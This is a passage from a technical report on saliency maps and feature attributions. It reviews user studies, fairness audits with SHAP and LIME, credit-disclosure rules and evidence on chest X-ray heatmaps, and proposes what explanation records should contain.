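| Why a sports car and not another car? | Sports car minus the sum of the other two | −2 | 1 |

The top three rows make sense. Wheels are the most important feature in the third row and irrelevant in the second, which is why a map should be printed with the question it answers. The last row shows a flaw in how the scores are calculated. Wheels support all three classes equally, but they get a negative score because the software subtracts the scores for two classes from the score for one. Subtracting the average of the other two classes would give 0 for wheels and 2 for the other feature, so a record should state how the software combined the classes.

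Elisha and colleagues also designed a version of the deletion test for each of four questions, blacking out between 10% and 90% of the image and summarizing how the probabilities changed. These are the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet; higher scores are better. IIA (iterated integrated attributions) extends integrated gradients to several layers of the network.

| Question | Expected change | IIA | Grad-CAM | SHAP | Integrated gradients |
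|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why the runner-up and not the predicted class? | Predicted class stays well ahead | 25.07 | 22.64 | 15.91 | 13.48 |
| Why this class and not the rest of its group? | Class falls, rest of the group rises | 5.38 | 4.52 | 3.32 | 2.68 |
| Why this group? | Whole group falls | 46.17 | 42.58 | 33.16 | 27.64 |
| Why this group and not another? | First group falls, second rises | 36.4 | 32.5 | 26.9 | 23.5 |

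They conclude from the higher scores in the last two rows that broad groups are easier to explain than narrow classes, but the rows aren't on the same scale. The formula for "Why this group?" averages the fall in probability over at least five classes. Probabilities add up to 1, so that average can't exceed 0.2, or 20%, and the reported 46.17 can't be a percentage calculated with this formula. The test in the first row doesn't subtract the starting gap between the two classes, so a map that highlighted nothing relevant could score well on a very confident model. Results for random removal would have shown how much of each score was due to the maps.

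Comparisons within a row are safer. IIA came first in every row, though three of the paper's four authors helped to invent it. The four methods also rank in the same order for all four questions, so the results give little reason to change methods when the question changes. Elisha and colleagues set out to take the user's perspective, but their tests involved no users. It is still unknown whether people misread fewer maps when the question is explicit, but printing the question takes almost no effort.

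### Whether people notice a faulty model

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether saliency maps help people spot a faulty model. In the study, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, the model's predictions and saliency maps, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. Some models had faults, such as random weights in the top layer or wrong labels in the training data.

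People rejected the models with those two faults mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong, not because of the maps. Another model had learned to recognize breeds by the background. Its median rating was 2 with both the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, compared with 4 for a normal model. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both models. Most participants explained their rating by saying that the map didn't highlight what they expected.

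Adebayo and colleagues stress that ratings of this model varied widely and that some people still recommended it. The warning is fair, but the result is also some of the better evidence for saliency maps. In a separate experiment on birds and dogs, the maps did highlight the background when the model relied on it. The main weakness is that everyone in the study saw maps, so we can't tell how people would have rated the models without them.

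A larger study added that comparison. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They told one group that the model might rely on a misleading signal and told the other group nothing. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested two explanations that aren't saliency maps. TCAV measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, affects a class, and influence functions find the training examples that most affected a prediction. The median ratings were:

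| Explanation | Not told, normal model | Not told, faulty model | Told, normal model | Told, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who hadn't been told about the signal. The table supports a weaker conclusion, that SmoothGrad maps made these people less sure about the faulty model but didn't lead them to reject it. Without an explanation, they rated the faulty model as highly as the normal one. With SmoothGrad, their median rating was 4 for the normal model and 3 for the faulty one, and their ratings of the faulty model were statistically significantly lower than those given without an explanation. People who knew to look for a signal gave the same median ratings with SmoothGrad, but their ratings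 of the faulty model didn't differ significantly from those given without an explanation.

False alarms may be one reason the maps weren't more convincing. The same paper compares maps from faulty models, which relied on a small tag in the image, with maps from normal models, which didn't. Adding the tag to other images moved more than 85% of them into the associated class for the faulty models, and fewer than 10% for the normal ones. On tagged photographs of dogs, the faulty model's plain gradient maps had a structural similarity of 0.71 to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, compared with 0.76 for the normal model's. Large dark areas can inflate this measure, so the true rate of false alarms may be lower. But the comparison doesn't support the idea that a bright tag proves the model uses it.

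Some signals hardly show up in a saliency map even when the user knows about them. All four methods in the paper did poorly on a blurred background, which has no distinct object to highlight. If none of the images a developer inspects contains the signal, they have to notice something odd in maps of ordinary images. For bone X-rays, three of the four methods gave clearly different maps for the normal and the faulty model on such images, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, but a developer who has only the faulty model can't make that comparison.

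*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score for comparing all kinds of explanation on this task, and argues more optimistically that some may reveal signals the user doesn't know about. That would show that the explanation contains the information a person needs to notice the signal, but not that the person would notice it.

Maps seem to help most when people choose between a few visible possibilities, such as the picture and the caption in the experiment by Yeh and colleagues. Adebayo and colleagues similarly advise developers who want to confirm a suspected signal to compute maps for images that contain it, and to explain the class that the signal goes with. Given the false alarms, the developer should then remove the signal and run the model again.

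### Whether maps improve decisions

For a doctor, the useful comparison is between AI advice with a map and the same advice without one. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a study that made this comparison. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans without AI (82.5% accuracy), then with an AI prediction (87.7%), and then with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map (88.5%). The last increase was about 7 more correct readings out of 875 and wasn't statistically significant. A small benefit is still possible, particularly since the surgeons had already used the prediction before they saw the map.

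The review rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. Several of the eight measured opinions, such as trust, instead of performance, but trust is only desirable when the AI is right. In one, 97 clinicians gave Grad-CAM high ratings for trust and clarity. In another, researchers randomly assigned 118 people who weren't medical experts to see counterfactual images, LIME or another saliency method. The counterfactual images scored highest on understanding, trust and satisfaction.

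Explanations can improve accuracy, as *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports. But that study included only cases where the AI's advice was correct, so anything that persuaded people to follow it would have helped. In a 2023 trial published in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians patient cases with AI predictions, some deliberately biased, and showed some of the clinicians image explanations as well. The biased predictions made diagnoses less accurate, and the explanations didn't significantly reduce the harm, even though they could have exposed the bias.

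A good control would be a meaningless explanation, such as one with the contribution scores shuffled among the features. If people do as well with shuffled scores as with real ones, the information in the scores isn't what helps them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* includes this kind of explanation in a small test with ten cases. Clinicians chose a dose on their own, then with the AI's recommendation, and then with an explanation whose scores the researchers had shuffled.

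Maps can also help with one task and not another. Adebayo and colleagues cite a study by Alqaraawi and colleagues in which saliency maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of little use for predicting its output on new images. Explanations can also slow people down. Lago and colleagues describe an experiment in which ordinary heatmaps didn't do so, but a more elaborate display of several explanations made people take 140% longer. Adding interactive arrows then cut the response time by 30% and raised accuracy by 30%, so poor results may sometimes be due to the display.

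### What to record about readers and display

The record should name the intended readers and the question they will use the map to answer, either "why A" or "why A and not B". It should describe the display in enough detail to reproduce it, including the colour scale and its numerical limits, any clipping, smoothing or threshold, and whether negative scores have their own colour. If anyone has tested the map with people, the record should give the number of participants and their background, the task, the result without the map, and the result when the model was wrong. If nobody has, the record should note this rather than cite a faithfulness score.

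The record also needs a short list of conclusions that the map doesn't support, in words the intended readers would use. For a bone X-ray model, it could read: "Bright areas raised the score for 'pre-puberty', but a radiologist would not necessarily use them. A bright hospital tag is not enough to conclude that the model relies on it; the model should also be run with the tag covered. A map that looks normal does not rule out a shortcut, especially one without a clear location, such as blur. The map is not a second opinion on the diagnosis, because it comes from the same model and can look convincing when the model is wrong."

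## Use in fairness audits and public disclosure

These warnings help only if someone passes them on, and for years most saliency scores stayed with the team that built the model. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organizations. Saliency methods were the most common kind of explanation, and Shapley values the most common saliency method. The usual readers were machine learning engineers checking their own models, followed by experts such as loan officers and content moderators. Organizations rarely showed the scores to the people affected by a decision.

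One company in the interviews produced Shapley values for banks' credit-risk models. Before launch, risk analysts reviewed these values as a plausibility check, to confirm that the model used the features a person would use. The company trusted LIME less because its results were counterintuitive. The banks' support staff could use the Shapley values to tell a customer something like "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Such percentages come from absolute values, so the customer also needs to know the sign of each Shapley value.

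Bhatt and colleagues also list how organizations judged their explanations in eight of these deployments. In three, the criterion was completeness, which exact Shapley values always satisfy, so meeting it is weak evidence that an explanation is good.

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in industry. In studies from before 2022, practitioners mostly improvised their interpretability work. Since 2023, many have described explicit goals, internal audits and requirements from regulators or clients. Fairness testing has also become more formal. But practitioners still misread or distrust interpretability results. Most of the evidence is what practitioners told interviewers, and only two of the 161 papers reported controlled experiments.

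### A fairness audit, step by step

According to *Beyond XAI* (2023), 26 of 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability also address fairness. In a fairness audit, saliency scores can help show whether a model uses a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law restricts discrimination. They can also show whether the model uses a proxy, another feature that carries information about the protected attribute.

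Suppose a bank's model scores applicants by adding their income points to a 10-point bonus for living in a favoured area. Groups A and B have the same number of applicants and the same incomes, but 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the area. The data include a column for group, which the model ignores.

The auditor first checks the group column's score. This score is zero for every applicant under independent replacement but could be non-zero with conditional values, as it was for the copied feature earlier, so the auditor has to know which value function the software used.

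Next, the auditor looks for proxies by trying to predict the group from the other columns. In this example, a guess based on the area alone is right 80% of the time. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of test on four public datasets about income, bar exams, intensive care and reoffending, and could predict sex or race clearly better than chance in all four. Deleting the protected column therefore leaves much of its information in the data.

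Removing every proxy may leave too little information for useful predictions. When Balagopalan and colleagues kept only the bar exam features that had no measurable link to race, every model gave the same prediction for all students.

A proxy affects decisions only if the model uses it, so the auditor needs the saliency scores. Relative to the average applicant, the area feature has a score of 5 for people who live there and −5 for everyone else. A common summary chart shows each feature's average absolute score. For the area feature, this average is 5 in both groups, so the difference between the groups doesn't appear in the chart. The average signed score is 3 in group A and −3 in group B, and the difference of 6 equals the gap between the groups' average outputs.

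This works for any method with completeness, as long as every applicant has the same baseline or reference data:

$$\bar f_A - \bar f_B = \sum_i \left(\bar\phi_{i,A} - \bar\phi_{i,B}\right)$$

The left side is the gap in average output between the groups, and each term on the right is one feature's share of it. The shared reference is essential because if the auditor compared each applicant with the average of their own group, both groups' average scores would be zero and the gap would disappear from the analysis.

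Saliency scores are probably most useful in an audit for turning a measured gap into a list of features to investigate. They can't settle whether the gap is unfair, which is a legal and moral question. A bank may have a good justification for using income, for example, and none for using an applicant's area. The scores also don't show whether error rates differ between groups. If the model wrongly refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 30% in the other, the auditor can find this only by comparing predictions with repayment records.

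### Why a low score does not establish fairness

In the bank example, the group column scored zero because the model ignored it. A protected attribute can also score zero when the model uses it directly.

Suppose a network subtracts 10 points from applicants whose sex is coded 1, and its output is flat near 0 and near 1 with a steep drop in between. The plain gradient for sex is zero for everyone, because nobody has a value in the middle. Integrated gradients detects the drop if the baseline's sex differs from the applicant's, but gives sex a score of zero if they match, as it does for any feature that matches its baseline.

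The way developers encode an attribute can also change its rank. Suppose an auditor compares an applicant from group A with a reference person from group B. The difference in group adds 4 to the model's output, and the difference in income adds 3. If a single column records the group, group ranks first. If the table instead has a yes/no column for each group, and the model adds 2 points for A and subtracts 2 for B, each column scores 2 and income ranks first, even though the model's decisions are the same. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) confirms that such encoding choices affect SHAP scores and warns auditors about them. An auditor should add up the signed scores of all columns that encode an attribute before ranking it.

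Boggust and colleagues interviewed a researcher who works with clinicians and studies model fairness, mostly on small tabular datasets. The researcher tests counterfactual fairness by inverting a person's sensitive attributes and checking that the decision stays the same, and ranked input sensitivity as essential for this work. A saliency method without this property could give sex a low score even though changing it changes the decision, and a hospital might then deploy a discriminatory model.

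A researcher hardly needs a saliency method to check whether a model directly uses a protected attribute. Running the model twice on a person's data, with only that attribute changed the second time, shows whether it affects the output for that person, without the researcher having to choose a baseline. Saliency scores are more useful afterwards, for finding what else drives the difference between groups.

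The inversion test changes only the protected attribute and leaves proxies untouched, so the bank's model would pass it. Changing one column can also produce an unrealistic input, such as a man with two past pregnancies. Applying the stricter definition of counterfactual fairness means estimating how the whole record would differ if the person had belonged to the other group, which requires assumptions about cause and effect.

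*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that explanations computed from a model's outputs alone can't reliably certify that the model is fair. That seems right, but an auditor without access to the model's internals can still test its fairness directly by inverting attributes and comparing refusal rates. Auditors should run these tests themselves because developers can manipulate explanations to make an unfair model look fair.

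### Explanations can be worse for some groups

An explanation method can also work less well for one group than for another. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a diagnostic model that wrongly relies on details such as the hospital's name. If the explanations reveal this for men but show only fever and heart rate for women, doctors will overrule the model for men and trust it for women. The women then get worse care, even though the model is equally bad for both groups.

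Balagopalan and colleagues measured how often LIME's simple model gives the same yes-or-no answer as the network it explains. The differences, in percentage points, were:

| Prediction | Groups | Worst group's shortfall from the overall average | Average difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 21.4 | 12.2 |
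| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Overall agreement was above 85% for every model, so agreement can be much lower for one group even when the average is high. When logistic regression replaced the networks, the shortfalls were at most 2 points, probably because logistic regression is linear, like LIME's simple model.

The group that receives less accurate explanations may not be the one an auditor expects. In the income data, it was men. With two groups, the worse-off group's shortfall from the overall average equals the gap between the groups times the other group's share of the data. Here the shortfall is 6.9 and the gap is 20.6, so the other group must make up about a third of the data, which is the share of women.

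Auditing a simple model in place of the real one can misstate the gap between groups. Suppose a network approves 60% of men and 40% of women, while its simple stand-in approves 55% and 50%. An audit of the stand-in would find a gap of 5 points instead of 20. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that this distortion always equals the difference between the stand-in's average errors for the two groups, here −5 points for men and +10 for women.

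Errors in opposite directions cancel when averaged. In the income data, the average errors for men and women differed by 0.8 points, although agreement differed by 20.6 points. LIME would have barely misled an auditor about the overall gap, but it would have given many men a wrong explanation of their own predictions. A record should report both differences.

SHAP showed no gaps in this test when it used every feature, because its scores add up to the model's output by design and so always reproduce the prediction. Shuffling the scores among the features would give the same result, since the total would not change. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited SHAP to a subset of features, as people often do to keep an explanation short.

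Dai and colleagues tested six methods on three datasets and found that SHAP and integrated gradients were *more* likely than the others to show differences between groups. The two results are compatible because the measures differ. For neural networks, Dai and colleagues added a little noise to every feature except the few that the method ranked highest, and recorded how much the predicted probability changed. A large change suggests that the method missed important features. They also found differences more often with non-linear models.

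Their measure can also differ between groups when the explanations are equally good, because noise changes probabilities near 50% more than those near 95%. If noise shifts the raw score by 0.1, a 50% probability changes by about 2.5 percentage points and a 95% probability by about 0.5. A group with many borderline cases would therefore seem to get worse explanations. Repeating the test with randomly chosen top features, separately for each group, would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

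Balagopalan and colleagues tried to narrow LIME's gaps by giving extra weight to cases that a first attempt got wrong. The gaps narrowed on three of the four datasets but didn't close. They also simulated decisions and found that larger gaps may lead to less accurate decisions for some groups, though a simulation can't show how real loan officers or doctors would react.

### Whether explanations help people notice unfairness

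Experiments with people give mixed results, and the kind of bias matters a lot. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which about 160 online participants saw explanations of a model that predicts reoffending. Some styles of explanation made the model seem less fair whatever it did, while others raised people's confidence in it. Different styles also exposed different problems, so a style that helped reveal unequal treatment of one defendant didn't necessarily help reveal a problem with the whole model.

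Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) found in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* that explanations helped people detect bias when the model used the protected attribute directly, but not when it used a proxy. Explanations also tended to make people agree more with the model's biased predictions. Telling people about the bias, or about the link between the proxy and the protected attribute, helped them recognize unfairness and make fairer decisions.

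That result is a good argument for documenting known proxies. Few people who see "university" highlighted in a loan decision will know that it reveals the applicant's sex, but the documentation can explain this in one sentence.

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked people to judge a model that guesses someone's occupation from a short biography. Highlighting words with an obvious link to gender led people to overrule predictions that matched gender stereotypes, while highlighting words that seemed relevant to the job led them to accept such predictions, including wrong ones. Neither kind of explanation helped people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. People reacted to the explanations' plausibility, meaning whether the highlighted words looked acceptable.

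Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) reviewed 175 articles for *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* and found seven typical claims about how explanations promote fairness. They judged many of these claims vague, weakly grounded in ethics, or poorly matched to what the methods can do. They recommend stating which method helps whom to achieve which kind of fairness. The claim "SHAP helps auditors find the features behind a gap in approval rates" can be tested, unlike the claim "SHAP makes lending fair."

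### When retraining changes the audit

Caraker and colleagues apply their impossibility theorem, which concerns rankings of correlated features across retrained models, to fairness audits. Suppose a proxy correlates strongly with an ordinary feature, the two are about equally important, and an auditor who examines one model flags the proxy if it ranks higher. According to a corollary of the theorem, the auditor has about a one-half chance of flagging the proxy, and the outcome depends on randomness in training.

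The corollary is correct if the two features are exactly equally important on average, but the stated condition is looser. For a single model, the condition allows the average difference in importance to approach two standard deviations of the variation between models. By the paper's formula, a difference of one standard deviation means that only 16% of retrained models reverse the features' order, so the audit result would be fairly predictable.

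Caraker and colleagues write that two auditors may disagree about the "same model architecture" trained with different random seeds, which is easy to misread. The auditors are looking at different models, so both may be right. A finding may therefore no longer hold after the bank retrains its model. An auditor also shouldn't clear a model because its proxy ranks fourth rather than first, since in the bank example the area caused a gap of 6 points wherever it ranked.

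How often retraining changes the order of features by importance varies a lot between datasets. Caraker and colleagues retrained models on 77 public datasets, and in 68% of them at least one correlated pair of features changed order in more than a tenth of models. No correlated pair did so in a set of 32,581 loans from Lending Club. Applicants' age and the length of their credit history correlated at 0.86, but age mattered about three times as much, so their order never changed.

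In a simulation with 25 models and 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on the model for 43.2% of the applicants. But five of the eight features were kinds of income, and the most frequent swap was between salary and bonus. If the notices had just given "income" as the reason, many of these people would have got the same notice whichever model was used.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of 25 models as a remedy, but this creates a legal problem here, because an applicant refused by one model would receive reasons that come partly from 24 others. A bank that wants averaged explanations should make its decisions with the averaged model. Otherwise it should explain the model it used and report closely related features as one reason.

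### What disclosure laws ask for

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific, principal reasons or tell them how to get those reasons. This requirement applies whatever model the lender uses. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

The official interpretations of Regulation B accept several ways of choosing the reasons, and two of them closely resemble saliency methods. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of applicants who only just qualified. For a model that simply adds up points, these shortfalls are exactly the Shapley values with that group as the reference, apart from the sign. The choice of group can change the main reason:

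| | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 15 |
| Average of all applicants | 35 | 22 |
| Shortfall | **15** | 7 |
| Average of applicants who just qualified | 28 | 30 |
| Shortfall | 8 | **15** |

The rule allows both answers. The comparison with people who barely qualified seems more helpful to someone who was refused, and the lender should state in the notice which comparison it used. The lender also has to keep the sign of each feature's contribution. If years at the same address raised the score by 20 points, ranking by absolute values would put the applicant's best feature at the top of the reasons for refusal.

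In the European Union, Articles 13 to 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation entitle people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the expected consequences, as Bhatt and colleagues note. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring. Its Article 13 requires providers to give deployers the information they need to interpret a system's output, including known or foreseeable risks and, where relevant, performance for particular groups. Article 86 lets people who are seriously affected by certain decisions ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

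*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment to the Act, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new date is December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The effect on Article 86 is less clear, because that article is in a separate chapter but depends on the same definition of a high-risk system. A record should therefore give a date for each article it cites.

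Caraker and colleagues argue that a provider may breach Article 13 by deploying a model with correlated features without disclosing that retraining can change the rankings. They present this as their interpretation, not legal advice. It goes too far because they set the threshold at any correlation above zero, which would cover almost every real dataset, including Lending Club's. Disclosure makes more sense when someone has measured the instability and the provider plans to retrain the model.

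| Duty | What saliency scores can supply | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B: reasons for refusing credit | Candidates for the principal reasons, if the scores are signed and come from the model that made the decision | What the applicant could change to qualify |
| GDPR, Articles 13–15: logic of an automated decision | Which data raised or lowered the output | How the organization turns the output into a decision, and the consequences |
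| AI Act, Article 13: information for deployers | Part of a guide to interpreting outputs | Known risks, error rates by group, tests of the saliency method |
| AI Act, Article 86: explanation for the affected person | The main factors in the model's output | How much the output counted, and what staff added or overruled |

None of these duties mentions a saliency method, so a heatmap or a list of SHAP values doesn't automatically satisfy any of them. Sarpong and Commey also warn that the scores are not causal effects. Before a bank tells an applicant "pay off your debt and you will qualify", it therefore needs to run the model again with the lower debt, and the result holds only until the bank changes the model.

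### Entries for each audience

The same record can serve auditors, regulators, deployers and affected people, but they need different parts of it.

| Audience | Entries to include |
|---|---|
| Auditor | Value function and shared reference data; encoding of protected attributes; how well other columns predict them; signed average scores by group; results of changing the attribute directly; faithfulness by group, with a random control; access to the model to repeat the tests |
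| Regulator | The duty and its date; model version; the rule that turns scores into stated reasons; approval and error rates by group; how often the main reason changes after retraining; who ran the tests |
| Deployer | Decisions the scores may and may not support; known proxies in plain words; groups for which explanations are less accurate; when to repeat the audit |
| Affected person | The main reasons, in words; the comparison group; the role of staff; what the reasons don't promise; how to correct the data or contest the decision |

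The auditor's entries take the most work, and some organizations will lack the data for them. A bank may not know its applicants' race, in which case the record should include the fact that nobody has measured group differences. If the bank has estimated race from names or addresses, the errors in those estimates can also differ between groups. Agreement rates for small groups need a confidence interval, because one changed answer in a group of 30 moves the rate by more than 3 percentage points.

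For deployers, the entry on proxies should name the proxy column and state how strongly it is linked to group membership. In the bank example, it could read: "The model doesn't use the group column. It gives 10 points for living in the favoured area, where 80% of group A and 20% of group B live. This accounts for the whole 6-point gap between the groups' average scores. A low saliency score for the group column is not evidence that the model treats the groups equally."

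The applicant doesn't need the numbers about methods. A notice could read: "We refused your application mainly because of your debt and your income, compared with applicants who just qualified. A computer model calculated your score, and a loan officer reviewed the result and didn't change it. Paying off part of your debt might not be enough to qualify. You can ask us to correct any of this information and to look at your application again."

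## A completed record for medical images

Published studies contain enough evidence to fill in much of the record a hospital would need when buying an X-ray classifier with heatmaps. The example here is integrated gradients applied to a network that detects pneumothorax (air trapped around a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays. This illustrative record combines results from several networks and does not describe a real product.

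Each entry gets one of three labels. "Established" means the entry holds for the method in general, "measured" means someone tested it on chest X-rays, and "unknown" means the studies used here don't settle it.

### Choosing the settings

The first entry in the record is the output being explained. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two classifiers that each check for 14 findings. A patient can have several findings at once, so each probability depends only on that finding's own raw score. They also averaged each probability over the X-ray and its mirror image, so a map of the upright image alone would explain only half of the calculation. The record therefore has to name both the finding and the orientation.

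A poorly chosen baseline can do more harm. Boggust and colleagues interviewed a radiologist who had never used saliency methods and who considered determinism, hyperparameter dependence and perceptual correspondence essential. The radiologist feared that a software vendor would leave an important setting at a value chosen for other kinds of data, with life-or-death consequences. The common default of a black baseline is an example, because it gives the black fracture line mentioned earlier a score of zero.

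Suppose a model detects a fracture by subtracting the brightness of the line from the brightness of the bone around it. The bone has a brightness of 0.6 and the line is black, at 0, so the output is 0.6. Integrated gradients gives these scores:

| Baseline | Score of the bone | Score of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Grey, same as the bone (0.6) | 0 | 0.6 |
| White (1) | −0.4 | 1 |

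Each row adds up to 0.6, so all three maps satisfy completeness. With the black baseline, the healthy bone gets the whole score and the fracture line gets none, even though brightening it would lower the output. A grey baseline shifts the problem to grey pixels, which then score zero.

The same error can occur with a pneumothorax because trapped air also looks dark on an X-ray. With a black baseline, the saliency map could show the air pocket as dim and highlight the brighter tissue beside it.

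As with the handwritten digits earlier, "Baseline: 0" would be ambiguous. Some X-ray files use 0 for white, and Chapagai and colleagues had to invert such files from two hospitals in Hanoi. For one of their networks, they also rescaled the pixels using averages from ImageNet photographs, so 0 then meant a shade of grey.

The record can use 25 steps, as in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines the method using "a baseline image" but doesn't specify the image's colour, which makes the results harder to interpret. If the baseline was black, that alone could explain some of the poor results for pneumothorax below.

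### Agreement with radiologists

The most detailed comparison with radiologists uses CheXlocalize, a set of chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and three others marked the same images independently to provide a human benchmark. The study tested seven saliency methods, including integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, and measured how much each map overlapped with the outline and how often its brightest point fell inside the outline (the hit rate).

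All seven methods did worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but on average its overlap was 24% lower than theirs and its hit rate 29% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where the hit rate was 66% lower. Small or irregular findings were harder to locate, probably in part because Grad-CAM's grid is coarse. On an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell of a 14 by 14 grid is about 140 pixels across. However, Grad-CAM's overlap was higher than the radiologists' for two findings, atelectasis and consolidation.

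A record should state that the team averaged each map over several saved versions of a network, and that maps from a single version had lower overlap for every finding. It should also state that the team smoothed the speckled integrated-gradients maps before measuring overlap, using a filter 100 pixels wide with one of the networks. A hospital that displays unsmoothed maps from a single version of a network can't assume it would get the same results.

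Arun and colleagues tested eight methods on two other public datasets, one of 10,675 X-rays for pneumothorax and one of 14,863 for pneumonia. They treated each pixel's score as a prediction that the pixel was diseased and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. This area is high when the top-scoring pixels cover the radiologist's marking and little else, and it would be 1 for a perfect map.

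| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (integrated gradients with SmoothGrad) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of earlier patients' markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average marking in the third row is the same picture for every patient, yet it scored higher than plain integrated gradients for both diseases. Someone who knew only where pneumonia usually appears would locate it better than someone who relied on the map. For pneumonia, maps from a trained network were also no better at locating the disease than maps from a network with random weights (*p* = 0.83), although training did help for pneumothorax.

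Arun and colleagues point out that saliency methods weren't designed to outline disease. They ran the comparison because clinical researchers were using the methods that way, and they recommend a detection or segmentation network for anyone who wants to locate disease.

### Random weights, retraining and faithfulness

Integrated gradients also failed the weight randomization test on both datasets. A method passed if its maps before and after randomization were less alike, on average, than its maps of two different X-rays. This standard is probably harsh for integrated gradients, which multiplies the gradients by the same image both times, as in the earlier experiment on handwritten digits, whereas maps of two patients don't share an image. Guided backpropagation passed on both datasets, although it drew almost the same map for trained and random networks in the bone X-ray example.

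Arun and colleagues tested what they call repeatability by training the same kind of network twice and comparing the maps. For integrated gradients, the average structural similarity was below 0.5 on both datasets, as it was between two different kinds of network. They chose 0.5 because it is the midpoint of the scale, so the threshold has no clinical meaning. These comparisons are between separately trained networks. If a radiologist runs the same trained network twice on the same X-ray with a fixed baseline, the map stays the same.

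High similarity would not necessarily have been a good result. XRAI's maps were the most similar after retraining (0.836 for pneumonia), but they also changed too little when the weights were randomized.

*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) tested whether the highlighted pixels affect the classifier's prediction, which none of the results above show. It kept only the most salient part of each chest X-ray and recorded the prediction score as that part grew. The area under the curve was 0.711 for integrated gradients, only 0.028 higher than the 0.683 for a random mask. Grad-CAM matched the radiologists' outlines best but scored 0.594, worse than the random mask.

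The random mask's high score is a reason for caution with this metric, since scattered fragments may be enough for a network to recognize the rest of the X-ray. The paper also advises caution, but because methods with more focused heatmaps scored poorly. That is a weaker reason, since a focused heatmap can still be unfaithful.

### Is the map wrong, or the model?

A saliency map can miss the radiologist's outline because the method misrepresents the model or because the model relies on something else. The CheXlocalize team distinguishes these combinations:

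| | Accurate map | Inaccurate map |
|---|---|---|
| Model relies on the disease | Good overlap | Poor overlap |
| Model relies on something else | Poor overlap | Poor overlap |

An inaccurate map can also overlap with the disease by chance. The team worries most about the top right cell, because a hospital might reject a good model based on an inaccurate map. In the bottom left cell, the map correctly shows that the model relies on a shortcut.

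Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to associate the tube with pneumothorax. Arun and colleagues note that much of the tube may lie outside the area a radiologist marks. An accurate map of this classifier would highlight the tube and therefore get a low overlap score, like the map that highlighted the road in the earlier car example.

Boggust and colleagues consider overlap a fair test only when the model is known to rely on the marked features. To separate the two causes, a developer could cover the tube in the image and run the classifier again, or test it on patients who had a pneumothorax but no tube yet.

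### Wrong findings with convincing maps

The CheXlocalize comparison covered only X-rays on which the finding was present, so it can't show what a map looks like when the classifier flags a finding that is absent. Chapagai and colleagues studied this with 25,554 X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center (the source of their training data), Stanford Hospital and the two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings their classifiers flagged were false positives, depending on the site and the network.

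They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. If the chest takes up 60% of the image and contains 90% of the map's total score, the concentration is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. They then calculated how often a correct finding had a higher value than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. These are the results for their convolutional network:

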